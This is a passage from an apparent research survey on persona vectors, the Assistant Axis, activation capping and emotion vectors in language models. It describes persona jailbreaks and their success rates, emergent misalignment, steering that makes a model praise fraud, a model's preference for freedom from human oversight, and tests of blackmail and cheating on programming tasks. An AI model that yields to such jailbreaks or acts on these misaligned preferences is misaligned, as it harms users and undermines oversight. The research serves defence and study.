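Another approach is to remove the persona directions during training so the model cannot use them. When Nadaf did this throughout a finetuning run, misaligned replies fell from 27.7 per cent to zero, while removing random directions changed nothing. But the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour in its training data. Riché's group, which scored methods on what the model still learned, found a similar technique less effective on average than preventative steering.

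### Which traits have a usable vector?

Chen's three main traits are all faults that a well-behaved assistant seldom shows. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) tested whether other traits work as well by running the pipeline on 53 traits, including empathy in a clinician and patience in a teacher. They called a trait natural if the unsteered model scored at least 70 out of 100 for it and steering added no more than 10 points. A trait was steerable if it started below 70 and rose by at least 10, and intractable if it started low and stayed there.

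| Model | Steerable | Natural | Intractable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 28 | 24 | 1 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 18 | 29 | 6 |

Steering raised hyperbole, hallucination and sycophancy most. It added little to traits such as resourcefulness and curiosity, which both models already showed, but this may partly reflect high starting scores that had little room to rise. One of the two models tested, gpt-oss-20b, was also the judge, which is a reason for some caution about the exact counts.

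Evil was among the intractable traits in gpt-oss-20b. The model refused to write evil replies, so the pipeline had no examples of the trait to average. Zeng and colleagues extracted an evil vector from a finetuned version of the model instead. Adding it steered the original model toward evil, although some refusals remained in its written reasoning. The pipeline's failure therefore did not mean that the model lacked an evil direction. An auditor relying on the standard pipeline would have had no vector for the most worrying trait on the list.

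Combining vectors is also less predictable than it first appeared. *PERSONA* (ICLR 2026) reports that personality traits have roughly perpendicular directions that researchers can add, scale and subtract. But when Zeng's group steered Qwen3-8B with all 171 pairs of 19 general traits, two steerable traits could badly weaken each other. This never happened when the model already showed one of the two traits. The group applied both vectors at full strength, so the size of the combined push may explain some of these failures.

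### Vectors taken from the default assistant

*Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours*, a paper at ICML 2026, raised a more basic objection. Researchers usually extract a trait vector while the model is acting as its default assistant. The paper extracted the vectors again after prompting the model to adopt other personas, and found that the model represented the same trait, such as assertiveness, differently under each one. The differences were consistent across traits and personas. As a result, vectors from different personas steered the model differently, and probes varied in how well they worked.

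This could make a monitor miss a trait. Suppose the directions for assertiveness in the default assistant and in some other character are 60 degrees apart. The cosine of 60 degrees is 0.5, so a projection onto the assistant's vector would register only half of the other character's assertiveness, and an alarm set at the usual level might never go off. This would happen after a jailbreak or a long drift away from the assistant, when a developer most needs the alarm. Chen's monitoring test doesn't show whether this happens, because it varied how strongly the prompts encouraged a trait and did not compare vectors extracted from different characters.

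Other results suggest that the problem has limits. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, also from ICML, trained probes on Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B to predict which of two tasks the model would choose. It found a single preference vector that continued to track the model's choices as different prompts changed them. Many personas apparently share some mechanisms. But a preference between tasks differs from a trait like assertiveness, so both findings can be right.

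Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, studied stability over training rather than across characters. They extracted vectors for evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour from successive checkpoints of the open model OLMo-3-7B. Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22 per cent of pretraining, although humour developed much later than evil. The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with their final versions, yet they could still steer the finished chat model. Steering evidently works with an imprecise vector because the experimenter can compensate by increasing its strength. Monitoring with such a vector can't be corrected unless someone knows how far the direction has turned.

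The obvious precaution is to extract the vectors again under each persona a model is likely to adopt. The automated pipeline makes this easy, but a jailbreak may produce a persona that nobody has anticipated.

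## The Assistant Axis and drift from the assistant persona

A persona vector describes one trait, but a model that stops acting as an assistant usually changes in many ways at once. In *The Assistant Axis* (January 2026), Christina Lu and colleagues instead mapped whole characters in three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They wanted to know where the default assistant lies among the characters a model can play, and what moves the model away from it.

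### A map of 275 characters

The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4 to help list 275 roles, from editor and lawyer to ghost, hive and leviathan. Claude also wrote five system prompts for each role. Under each prompt, the model answered the same 240 questions, such as how it views people who take credit for others' work. This gave 1,200 replies per role. The researchers also collected 1,200 replies from the model acting as itself.

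A judge model separated replies that fully adopted the role from those in which the model still called itself an AI but showed some of the role's attributes. For each role, the researchers took each kind of reply with at least ten examples and averaged the middle-layer activations over all the reply tokens. Each average is a role vector, so a role like "robot" could have two, one for full and one for partial role-play. Each model had between 377 and 463 role vectors.

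The researchers then used principal component analysis, which subtracts the average of a set of points and finds the direction along which the points vary most. This direction is the first component. The second is the direction at right angles to the first that captures the most remaining variance, and so on. A few components covered most of the differences between characters. It took 4 components to cover 70 per cent of the variance in Gemma, 8 in Qwen and 19 in Llama.

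The first component was much the same in all three models. The roles of bard, ghost and leviathan were at one end, and those of evaluator, reviewer and consultant were at the other. The model's default activation was also near the second end, only 0.03 of the roles' range away from it. On the next nine components, the default activation was at least 0.27 of the range from either end. Lu's group therefore identified the second end of the first component with the assistant.

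The choice of roles probably influenced this result. Principal component analysis can only find differences among the characters in its input, and a list with many ghosts and oracles will show a large difference between fantastical and professional characters. When the researchers repeated the analysis with 240 traits, they got a similar first component, with "calm" and "conscientious" at one end and "flippant" and "bitter" at the other. This is somewhat reassuring, although Claude helped write the list of traits too.

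For most of their experiments, they defined the Assistant Axis as a difference in means:

v = (average default activation) − (average of the fully role-playing vectors)

Anthropic's summary for general readers and *Where is the Mind?* (2026), a philosophical paper, both use the name "Assistant Axis" for the first principal component. The two directions are similar, with a cosine similarity above 0.71 at the middle layer, but they aren't interchangeable. In Llama 3.1 70B, an earlier version of one of the models, the first component did not clearly separate assistant-like characters from others.

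### Did the axis exist before post-training?

Lu's group had the base version of Gemma read the role-play replies that the chat version had written. The first components of the two models had a cosine similarity of 0.93, though some of this agreement may come from both models processing identical text. The result shows that the base model already distinguishes these characters when it reads, but not that it would play them in the same way.

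Steering gave more direct evidence. The researchers took the axis from the chat versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and added it to the base models as they completed openings like "My job is to". Steering towards the assistant end made the speaker more often a therapist, a consultant or someone in another supportive or professional job, and less often someone with a religious or spiritual purpose. The axis therefore had a meaning before post-training, though it seems to have represented helpful people more than AI systems.

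This fits *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), which proposed a month later that a model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining and that post-training brings out and refines one of them. Moskvoretskii and colleagues similarly concluded from their work on single traits that post-training adjusts how strongly a persona shows rather than building a new one.

### Steering towards and away from the assistant

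The researchers first steered the models away from the assistant end of the axis. They chose 50 roles, such as lawyer and debugger, that the models normally played while still presenting themselves as an AI, and asked questions like "What is your name?" In the debugger role, Qwen normally gave its own name and developer. With steering, it said it was Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. With stronger steering, it called itself C-17 and prayed to "the god of the code".

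All three models took on other identities more often when steered this way, but the identities differed. Qwen tended to invent human lives, Gemma tended to take on nonhuman characters, and Llama was evenly split between the two. At high strengths, Gemma and Llama wrote mystical, theatrical prose whatever their role. The far end of the axis is an average of many characters, so it need not produce the same one in every model.

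Steering towards the assistant significantly reduced the rate of harmful answers to jailbreaks, and steering away raised it slightly. The test used 1,100 jailbreaks, each combining a harmful persona with a question that invited a harmful answer. Without steering, the models gave harmful answers to between 65.3 and 88.5 per cent of them, compared with at most 4.5 per cent when they received the question alone.

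Most of the steered replies still engaged with the question but gave harmless advice, though some published examples are less reassuring. When Qwen was playing a human trafficker and was asked how it finds its targets, it gave bland recruitment advice that still mentioned identifying people "who may be vulnerable". The paper reports no comparison with random directions of the same size. Random disturbance might prevent some harmful replies by making the model less capable, but it would not explain why steering in the opposite direction made jailbreaks more successful.

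### Which conversations cause drift

Lu and colleagues use "persona drift" for movement away from the assistant end of the axis during a conversation, whether or not anyone intended it. To measure it, they had another AI model play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns about coding, writing, emotional problems or the nature of AI. They ran 100 conversations on each subject and repeated the experiment with three different models as the user.

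Coding conversations kept all three models near the assistant end of the axis. Writing conversations mostly did too, although Gemma drifted somewhat when users asked for a particular creative voice. Therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI moved all three models away from the assistant end, and the philosophical discussions had the larger effect in Llama.

Where a reply fell on the axis depended heavily on the user's latest message. A simple statistical model using only the meaning of that message could explain 53 to 77 per cent of the variance in the reply's position, but only about 10 per cent of the variance in how far the reply had moved from the previous one. Requests for checklists, technical explanations or edits kept the model near the assistant end, while emotional disclosures and demands that it describe its inner experience moved it away. A therapy conversation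 may therefore stay far from the assistant end partly because the user keeps sending emotional messages.

A conversation could also move the model back toward the assistant persona. In one example, a jailbreak made Qwen play a broker of inside information, and it answered several unethical requests. The user then asked for ordinary explanations, such as how a hobby trader should do research, and Qwen's activations returned to the assistant range. When the user next asked about getting a fake passport, Qwen refused in half of the repeated runs.

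Distance from the assistant end moderately predicted harmful answers. The researchers put a model into a role in the first turn, then asked a harmful question in the second. The correlation between the model's position in the first turn and its rate of harmful answers was 0.39 to 0.52, so position accounted for roughly 15 to 27 per cent of the variation. Models near the assistant end very rarely gave harmful answers. The character also mattered, since demons gave more harmful answers than angels at about the same distance from the assistant.

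The finding about coding may not extend to long sessions. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) used records of real work with coding agents, including one session of 9,643 agent steps. They copied this session at 12 points and asked each copy unrelated questions, such as its favourite programming language. A model that would normally say it has no preferences might answer "Python". A judge scored the answers from 0 to 3 for how assistant-like they were. In 17 of 23 models, the score was at least 0.30 points lower after the session than after meaningless filler text of the same length. The drop often appeared by the first point they measured and did not grow steadily afterwards.

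These results don't directly contradict Lu's. Ding and colleagues measured the style of answers to personal questions, and a preference for Python is not dangerous. Lu and colleagues measured activations while the model was answering coding questions, which pull it towards the assistant end of the axis. A model could stay stable on the axis throughout a coding session and still answer a personal question differently afterwards.

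### Activation capping

A developer could prevent drift by adding the Assistant Axis to every activation, but this would also change replies that were already fine. Anthropic considered that a risk to the model's capabilities. Activation capping instead sets a threshold τ and changes only activations whose projection on the axis is below it:

h ← h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here v has length 1. Above the threshold, the minimum is 0 and h stays the same. Below it, the formula adds just enough of v to bring the projection up to τ. For example, take two tokens with projections of 0.6 and 3.8, and a threshold of 2:

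| Intervention | First token's projection | Second token's projection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 3.8 |
| Add 1.4v to every token | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| Activation capping at 2 | 2.0 | 3.8 |

Despite its name, this kind of capping sets a minimum. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) applies the idea to models that exploit flaws in how their work is scored. It calls a minimum a "floor" and uses "cap" only for a maximum.

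Lu's group capped different ranges of layers, using thresholds at several points in the distribution of projections from their earlier role and trait experiments. The 25th percentile worked best, applied at 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. They did not report capping results for Gemma. According to the paper, the 25th percentile is also roughly the average projection of ordinary assistant replies. If so, a fair number of ordinary activations must fall below it, and capping probably alters normal replies more often than one would expect from Anthropic's phrase "light-touch intervention".

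With the best settings, capping reduced harmful replies to the persona jailbreaks by nearly 60 per cent, although the figure in Anthropic's summary is "roughly 50%". Performance did not fall overall on four benchmarks covering instruction following, general knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence, and some scores rose slightly. These results are good, but the protection is far from complete. If 65 to 88 per cent of jailbreaks work without capping, a 60 per cent reduction means 26 to 35 per cent still work. The researchers also chose the settings using the same kinds of tests they report results on. They give no benchmark scores for constant steering, so the paper doesn't show how much better capping preserves the model's capabilities.

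They also replayed several troubling conversations with capping on. In one, a simulated user came to believe they were awakening a conscious AI and mentioned their family was worried. The ordinary Qwen model told them, "You are a pioneer of the new kind of mind." With capping, it hedged and encouraged healthier behaviour. In another, Llama had encouraged a user who hinted at suicide, while the capped version recognised the user's distress. The researchers kept the user's messages the same in each replay, so these cases don't show how a person would have responded to the capped model.

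A threshold can also fail outside the language in which researchers set it. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) extracted the axis from Qwen3-32B in 31 languages. Their English axis had a cosine similarity of 0.964 with the original. The axes for the other languages ranged from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili, and languages with less text on the web tended to be less similar. Noise explains little of the Swahili result, since two separate Swahili extractions had a similarity of 0.886. In all 30 other languages, the model's average default activation fell below the English threshold. Capping would therefore alter ordinary replies in those languages, especially those with the least text on the web.

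Steering carried over between languages much better than the threshold did. Yoo and colleagues tested a role-play jailbreak in nine languages. Without steering, Qwen clearly helped with 51.1 per cent of harmful requests. Steering towards the assistant lowered this to 22.9 per cent, and steering away raised it to 57.7 per cent. When they steered away, using a language's own axis instead of the English one raised the rate by only 2.1 percentage points on average.

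### More than one dimension

Lu and colleagues acknowledge that a single straight line is probably too simple to describe the assistant. They also note that none of their three models was a frontier or reasoning model, and that their list of roles was incomplete. Later work shows some of what the axis leaves out.

In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) returned to feature dictionaries to compare Gemma 3 4B acting as the default assistant, playing one of four roles, and writing stories about characters. After filtering out features that depended on the prompt's wording, they found 44 features in a middle layer that the assistant and role-play settings shared, but only 7 that the assistant and story settings shared. When the model plays a dog or a factory robot, it apparently keeps much of the assistant and adds to it, whereas the characters in its stories share little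 with the assistant. The Assistant Axis measures how far a role is from the assistant, but not which parts of the assistant remain.

Danilov's group also found features that distinguish detached assistant replies from immersed role-play or storytelling, a state they call Immersive Simulation Mode. The assistant sometimes entered this state and became theatrical when a user expressed strong emotion, even without a role-play prompt. Gemma entered it immediately, while Llama 3.1 8B drifted into it over several turns. The researchers regard it as a feature-level counterpart to drift along the Assistant Axis. They deliberately used emotional prompts, so the experiment doesn't show how common the state is in ordinary use.

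Finetuning can also change the map itself. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) measured how many directions carry the differences between prompted personas in a Qwen3 model. The measure is

PR = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

where λᵢ is the variance along principal component i. Four components with equal variance give a value of 4, and if one of them has nearly all the variance, the value is close to 1. After finetuning on insecure code, the value fell, especially near the output. The model was representing different characters in a less varied way, and someone who measured only its position on the Assistant Axis could have missed the change.

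## How emotion vectors were found in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and what they track

The emotion in a text can change within a sentence, whereas a persona usually lasts for a whole reply or longer. Even when nobody has asked it to play a character, Claude may sound enthusiastic about a creative project or frustrated when its code keeps failing. To investigate this, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues looked for vectors for 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, April 2026). They first worked out what the vectors represent and then steered the model with them. They did not address whether the model feels anything.

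### From stories to vectors

The method resembles the persona-vector pipeline, with stories in place of system prompts:

1. List 171 emotion words, from "happy" and "afraid" to "droopy" and "vindictive".
2. Have Sonnet 4.5 write 12 one-paragraph stories for each emotion on each of 100 topics, such as a neighbour who wants to install a fence. The prompt forbids the emotion word and its direct synonyms, so the story has to convey the emotion through actions, bodily sensations, thoughts and dialogue.
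3. Run the model on each story and average its residual-stream activations from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent.
4. Average these over the 1,200 stories for each emotion, then subtract the average across all the emotions.
5. Run the model on emotionally neutral transcripts, find the principal components that together explain half of the variance in those activations, and remove them from every emotion vector.

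For an emotion e, the last two steps are

v_e = (average h on stories about e) − (average h across all emotions)

v_e ← v_e − Σₖ (v_e · pₖ) pₖ

where each pₖ is a neutral component of length 1. The second line is the same arithmetic as ablation, applied to the vector instead of an activation. The subtraction cancels Claude's prose style and most differences in subject, because every emotion has stories on the same 100 topics. The neutral components should capture variation that has nothing to do with emotion. Removing them made the readings less noisy from token to token, but the main findings held without this step.

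An early look at emotion-related dictionary features helped set the project's direction, but the emotion vectors are differences in means, computed without a dictionary, so they cover only the emotions on the list. In *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, Peiris (2026) suspects that the vectors are a projection of the model's richer representation of situations onto human emotion words.

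### Checks on ordinary text

Most of the results come from one layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. Sofroniew and colleagues first ran the vectors over large collections of web text, books and chat logs, and confirmed that the passages that activated each vector most strongly illustrated the corresponding emotion. The vectors also raise the logits of related words, such as "urgent" and "bankrupt" for "desperate", "grief" and "tears" for "sad", and "conscience" and "blamed" for "guilty".

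*Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) repeated the method on the base version of Google's Gemma 2 27B and examined the strongest activations more closely. For 90 of the 171 vectors, the token with the highest activation across 47,274 documents was a numeral, a punctuation mark, a space or a function word. Often it was the digit in "NAME_1", a placeholder for a person's name in anonymised chats. Random directions peaked on these kinds of tokens even more often. Among the top 20 documents for each emotion, 148 in total contained the emotion's own word, but activation peaked on that word in only 9 of them.

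The passages around these peaks generally suited the emotion, with exceptions such as a combustion engine patent that ranked high for both "desperate" and "surprised". In Gemma, the vectors are good at finding emotional passages but bad at locating the emotion within them. The same may be true of Claude, where the published examples highlight whole stretches of text.

Finding emotional passages is a fairly easy test, since a list of sad words would also find sad text. Sofroniew's group also wrote 12 prompts that imply an emotion without naming it, such as one from a user whose dog has died after fourteen years. The matching vectors were active on these prompts too. All 12 also activated the "loving" vector, including one about a colleague who takes credit for the user's work. The researchers connect this with Claude's tendency to reply with empathy.

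The most convincing check varied only the dose in a prompt where a user reports feeling great after taking Tylenol (paracetamol) and asks for help getting more. The dose was either 1,000 mg, which is safe, or 8,000 mg, which could be fatal. In the early layers, the "terrified" vector showed no clear difference between the two. In later layers, it was more active for the dangerous dose, especially just before the reply. No word in the prompt is frightening, and the user is cheerful in both versions, so the vector must reflect some understanding of what the dose means.

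### The geometry of the vectors

Similar emotions have similar vectors. Fear is close to anxiety, and sadness is close to grief, while joy and sadness point in roughly opposite directions. When the researchers sorted the vectors into ten groups, one contained joy, excitement and elation, and another contained anger, hostility and frustration.

In a principal component analysis of the emotion vectors, the first component explains 26 per cent of the variance and runs from fear and panic to joy and optimism. The second explains 15 per cent and separates calm, reflective states from angry or playful ones. These components resemble valence (how pleasant a feeling is) and arousal (how intense it is), the two dimensions psychologists have long used to describe emotion. Across 45 of the emotions that human volunteers had rated in a 1977 study, the first component had a correlation of 0.81 with valence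 and the second had a correlation of 0.66 with arousal. The other 59 per cent of the variance lies outside these two components, so much of what distinguishes one emotion from another is neither valence nor arousal.

Sofroniew and colleagues do not find this structure particularly surprising and treat it as a sanity check. They expect that a simple embedding model, which turns text into lists of numbers, might show similar structure on the same stories.

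Hollowell's results for Gemma support this view. He built emotion vectors from the model's embedding table, which stores a fixed list of numbers for each token that the model looks up before the first layer. Valence correlated with the human ratings at 0.48 in these vectors, compared with 0.72 two-thirds of the way through the model. The vectors for "afraid" and "scared" already had a cosine similarity of 0.96. Much of the geometry therefore comes from the words in the stories and requires no computation by the layers. Arousal is the exception, with a correlation that rose from 0.18 in the embedding table to 0.67 in the later layer.

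### The emotion at the current token

The geometry does not show whether a vector represents the emotion of the user, the assistant or somebody they are discussing. To separate the first two, Sofroniew's group wrote eight prompts in which the user's emotion differs from the one a good reply would express. In one, a user is sure that weeks of sharp chest pains are nothing to worry about.

The researchers took readings of the emotion vectors at the punctuation mark that ends the user's message and at the colon after "Assistant", where the model has read everything but has not started to reply. The two sets of readings were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.11. The researchers then averaged the readings over the first 20 tokens of the model's reply. This average had a correlation of 0.87 with the readings at the colon, compared with 0.59 for those at the end of the user's message. The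 model has apparently already prepared the emotional tone of its answer by the time it reaches the colon. The test used only eight prompts, although the gap between the two correlations is large.

The researchers concluded that the vectors are local, meaning that they represent the emotion relevant to the current phrase or the one about to follow, not a character's lasting state. Earlier context still affects them. In another test, a user says that a marriage has been going either "really good" or "really hard" lately, then describes an anniversary party in identical words. Early layers differed mainly at the changed word, while later layers kept some of the difference throughout the party description. In the happier version, the "happy" vector was much more active before the reply.

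Two further tests gave similar results:

- **Negation.** Early layers responded in much the same way to a user who was feeling an emotion and one who was not. By the late layers, the reading for the negated emotion had dropped to near zero.
- **Two people.** The researchers described one person with one emotion and a second person with another, then referred back to each. At a word like "her", the vector for that person's emotion became active again in the later layers, while the other person's stayed low.

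The second test suggests that a model can follow several people's emotions without keeping any of them constantly active, by using attention to retrieve an emotion from earlier tokens when it becomes relevant. These vectors would mostly follow the emotion of the current sentence, whereas a person who has had terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful one.

The same local pattern appeared in transcripts from more than 6,000 of Anthropic's test scenarios. When a user asked about an attached contract that did not exist, the "surprised" vector was low during the request and rose sharply as Claude wrote that there was no file. During a long coding session, "desperate" rose when Claude noted how many tokens it had used. In transcripts from the model's training, "panicked" was active when Claude found that a user account it had to edit did not exist. The researchers picked these cases from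 the highest-scoring transcripts, so they do not show how common such reactions are.

### The search for a lasting emotional state

The story vectors might be unsuited to finding a lasting state. Every story expresses its emotion throughout, so averaging over stories favours expressed emotion. The researchers therefore generated dialogues in which a character has a stated emotion but may not show it, and trained a logistic regression classifier to identify the emotion from the activations. With 15 emotions, random guessing would be right 6.7 per cent of the time.

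| What the character does | Accuracy on held-out dialogues |
|---|---|
| Expresses the emotion naturally | 71.3% |
| Hides it | 76.0% |
| Discusses a neutral topic | 38.6% |
| Writes a story | 76.0% |
| Discusses other people | 82.6% |

When the researchers applied the classifier's directions to ordinary documents, the activations were very weak and the top passages had little discernible emotional content. They concluded that the classifier had probably learned quirks of the generated dialogues. The held-out dialogues came from the same generator and would have shared those quirks, so the classifier could score well on them without tracking emotion.

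The failure rules out only a lasting linear state that this classifier could find. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that the model could store a lasting state nonlinearly, or leave it implicit in the information that attention keeps for earlier tokens. The search also unexpectedly found a direction for deflected emotion, as when a character stays outwardly calm in a situation that would normally make them angry.

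The group also looked for emotion vectors specific to the assistant, using dialogues in which the human and the assistant had independently chosen emotions. They found two sets of directions, one for the emotion of whoever is speaking and one for the emotion of the other participant. The two sets were nearly perpendicular, but the emotions were arranged similarly within each. The current speaker's vectors were almost the same whether the human or the assistant was speaking, and they resembled the story vectors. Replacing the labels "Human" and "Assistant" with "Person 1" and "Person 2" made little difference. Claude therefore seems to represent its own character's emotions with the same representations it uses for anyone else's, which it probably learned during pretraining.

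### What post-training changed

To see what post-training had changed, the researchers applied the same vectors to the base model and the finished Sonnet 4.5. They took readings at the colon before the reply, on neutral questions and on emotionally difficult prompts. The two models' readings correlated at 0.83 on the neutral questions and 0.67 on the difficult prompts, so post-training preserved much of the pattern.

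Post-training increased the activation of the "brooding", "reflective", "vulnerable", "gloomy" and "sad" vectors, and reduced the activation of the "playful", "exuberant", "enthusiastic", "spiteful" and "obstinate" vectors. Across the emotions, the changes on neutral questions had a correlation of 0.90 with the changes on difficult prompts. Post-training seems to have shifted the model's general tone towards lower valence and arousal, with somewhat larger shifts on difficult prompts.

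The replies changed in a similar way. When a user called the model basically perfect, the base model said it was flattered, while the finished model said such praise made it "a bit uncomfortable". Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that training moved Claude away from both sycophantic enthusiasm and defensive hostility. That would explain why the "enthusiastic" and "spiteful" vectors both fell, even though one emotion is positive and the other negative.

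This comparison assumes that each vector means the same thing in both models, which Anthropic's researchers did not test by extracting vectors from the base model separately. *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (Hollowell, 2026) extracted vectors separately from the base and instruction-tuned versions of three Gemma 2 models, and found that tuning hardly changed how similar the emotions were to one another. This is reassuring, but it does not fully support the assumption, because the similarities would also stay the same if tuning had rotated all the vectors together.

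Gemma's activations shifted differently from Claude's. In the 27-billion-parameter model, tuning lowered "reflective", "nostalgic" and "guilty", and raised "resigned", "docile" and "nervous". The largest Gemma model's shifts also agreed only weakly with those of the two smaller ones. Claude's brooding tone therefore probably comes from how Anthropic trained it rather than from post-training in general. However, Hollowell used different prompts and averaged over whole dialogues, so the two sets of results are not strictly comparable.

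### Repeating the work on open models

Anthropic released neither its code nor its stories, so other researchers had to reconstruct the method. In the closest replication, Hollowell had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write another 205,200 stories to the same design. He read 300 of them and judged that 298 clearly depicted the intended emotion. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) used only nine stories per emotion and two open models.

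| Model | First component's share of variance | Correlation with valence | Correlation with arousal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26% | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Gemma 2 2B, base | 31.6% | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Gemma 2 2B, tuned | 31.9% | 0.76 | 0.36 |
| Gemma 2 9B, base | 29.8% | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| Gemma 2 9B, tuned | 29.2% | 0.78 | 0.55 |
| Gemma 2 27B, base | 26.7% | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Gemma 2 27B, tuned | 27.3% | 0.77 | 0.58 |
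| Apertus-8B | – | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | – | 0.83 | 0.41 |

The last two rows come from van der Ben's group and slightly overstate those models' results, because they show the best result from any layer and either of two sets of stories. The Gemma 2 rows use a layer fixed in advance.

A clear valence axis appears in every model, though not always at the same depth. In Apertus-8B it emerged only in the second half of the network. In Gemma-4-E4B it peaked early, and with one set of stories the correlation fell from 0.79 at layer 13 to almost nothing by layer 18. A researcher who checked that model only at two-thirds depth could have concluded that it had no valence axis.

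Arousal is much less stable. In the base version of Gemma 2 2B, taking the reading one layer later raised its correlation from 0.50 to 0.66. The correlation also depends on the stories used. Both of van der Ben's models exceeded 0.4 on stories written by Gemma, but neither exceeded 0.21 on stories written by Apertus. The choice of emotions matters too. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026), which used 27 emotions, found arousal spread over several secondary components, and recovered it with a correlation of 0.87 only by fitting a combination of components to arousal scores. When Hollowell cut his list to 27 emotions, the median correlation for the second component in Gemma fell to 0.43. He therefore does not count arousal as replicated, even though his main figure of 0.67 almost matches Claude's.

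Agreement between models is also weaker evidence than it looks. Using four-fifths of the emotions, Hollowell fitted a rotation and a single change of scale to map one Gemma model's vectors onto another's. This mapping placed almost every remaining emotion closest to its own counterpart. But when the two models read stories on different topics, word counts from the stories matched the emotions about as well. Much of what the models share may therefore come from the stories.

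These replications mostly concern geometry, the least surprising part of the original work. Hollowell notes that the token-level findings remain untested in Gemma. However, Hong (2026) reports in the self-published *Reproduction Report (Part 1)* that the vectors in Llama 3.1 8B also detect implied emotions and respond when only a number in the prompt changes.

### Emotion features in dictionaries

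*AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures* (2025), which appeared ten months before the Claude study, used sparse autoencoder (SAE) dictionaries to find emotion features in two families of language models. These features predicted human ratings of words in several languages and could steer the emotional tone of a model's text. Sofroniew and colleagues describe the resulting space as organised by valence and arousal, like their own. Because an SAE learns its features without a list of emotion words, this agreement is better evidence for the two dimensions than another replication using the Claude study's method would be.

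Individual emotions match less neatly. *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) searched for features that make a model express particular emotions. A single feature was enough for joy in Gemma, but Llama expressed joy only when the researchers combined a feature for excitement with one for a reverent, grateful speaker. The story recipe would not reveal this difference because it produces exactly one vector for each word on the list.

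## What changed when researchers steered with emotion vectors

To test whether emotion vectors affect what a model does or only track the mood of a conversation, Sofroniew and colleagues added and subtracted them while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was running. Earlier emotion steering had mostly aimed at tone. *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures*, for example, used a classifier to sort steered sentences into seven emotional categories. The Claude study also tested the model's decisions, such as whether to blackmail someone or cheat on a programming task.

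The researchers first tested how steering affected tone. They had Claude continue "He feels" while steering at a strength of 0.5, or half the average length of an activation at the steered layer. Each vector made its own emotion word more likely and the other emotions' words less likely. Replies to "How do you feel?" shifted less, and the model was more likely to say it was unsure whether it felt anything. The researchers also asked "What just happened?" to check whether the vectors carried events from the stories they were derived from. Claude still answered that the conversation had only just started.

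Steering with vectors for the current speaker's emotions also had different effects from steering with vectors for the other person's. Given only the prompt "Hi, Claude," the model wrote "I don't know who to tell" and asked for help when steered with the current speaker's "afraid" vector. When steered with the vector for a frightened conversation partner, it wrote "You're safe."

### Preferences between activities

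The first decisions were choices between 64 activities, such as explaining science in simple terms, scheduling meetings and helping to plan a terrorist attack. The researchers asked Claude which of two activities it would prefer, for every pair in both orders, and compared the logits of the two answers. They then turned the 4,032 comparisons into Elo scores, a rating system best known from chess. On the usual Elo scale, the probability of choosing activity A over activity B is

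P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where R_A and R_B are the two scores. Equal scores give 50 per cent. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2465, formatting data into tables 1374, and defrauding elderly people 583.

Next, the researchers asked Claude how it would feel about each activity and measured the emotion vectors on the words that described it. Across the 64 activities, the "blissful" reading correlated with the Elo score at 0.71 and the "hostile" reading at −0.74. Some activities didn't fit this pattern. The most preferred activity, openly admitting uncertainty, had a "blissful" reading of only 0.004, while working on something "genuinely boring" had a low Elo score but a reading of 0.023.

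To test causation, the researchers steered on the words of half the activities, left the other half unsteered and repeated all the comparisons. The "blissful" vector raised the steered activities' scores by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. By the formula above, if two activities had equal scores and only one was then steered, Claude would choose the steered one 77 per cent of the time with the "blissful" vector and 15 per cent of the time with the "hostile" vector.

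The researchers repeated this with 35 vectors. The effect of steering with each vector correlated at 0.85 with that vector's original correlation with preference. This is stronger evidence than the two examples because readings from the unsteered model predicted which vectors would raise preferences, which would lower them and roughly by how much, a pattern that general disruption would not produce. The correlation was 0.87 in the base model, so the link between emotion and preference probably comes from pretraining. Post-training mainly changed preferences for unsafe and misaligned activities. For instance, the preference score for being free from human oversight fell from 1619 to 620.

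The experiment's weakness is its steering strength, which was again 0.5. The unsteered "blissful" readings for the activities ranged from −0.019 to 0.038. If these are cosine similarities, like the study's readings elsewhere, that range spans about 6 per cent of an activation's length, and the steering was nearly nine times larger. An appendix shows that steering can change how the model understands an activity. The researchers asked Claude to describe defrauding elderly people while they steered it towards "blissful". At 0.3, it called the activity "delightful and heartwarming". At 0.5, it no longer mentioned fraud and talked about brightening someone's day. Some of the 212 points may therefore reflect a preference for whatever pleasant activity the model now interpreted the words as describing.

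The appendix also reports that the correlation between the vectors and preference was similar at every layer, but steering had a strong effect only in the middle layers. A correlation at a given layer is therefore not enough to show that steering there will have a strong effect.

### Blackmail

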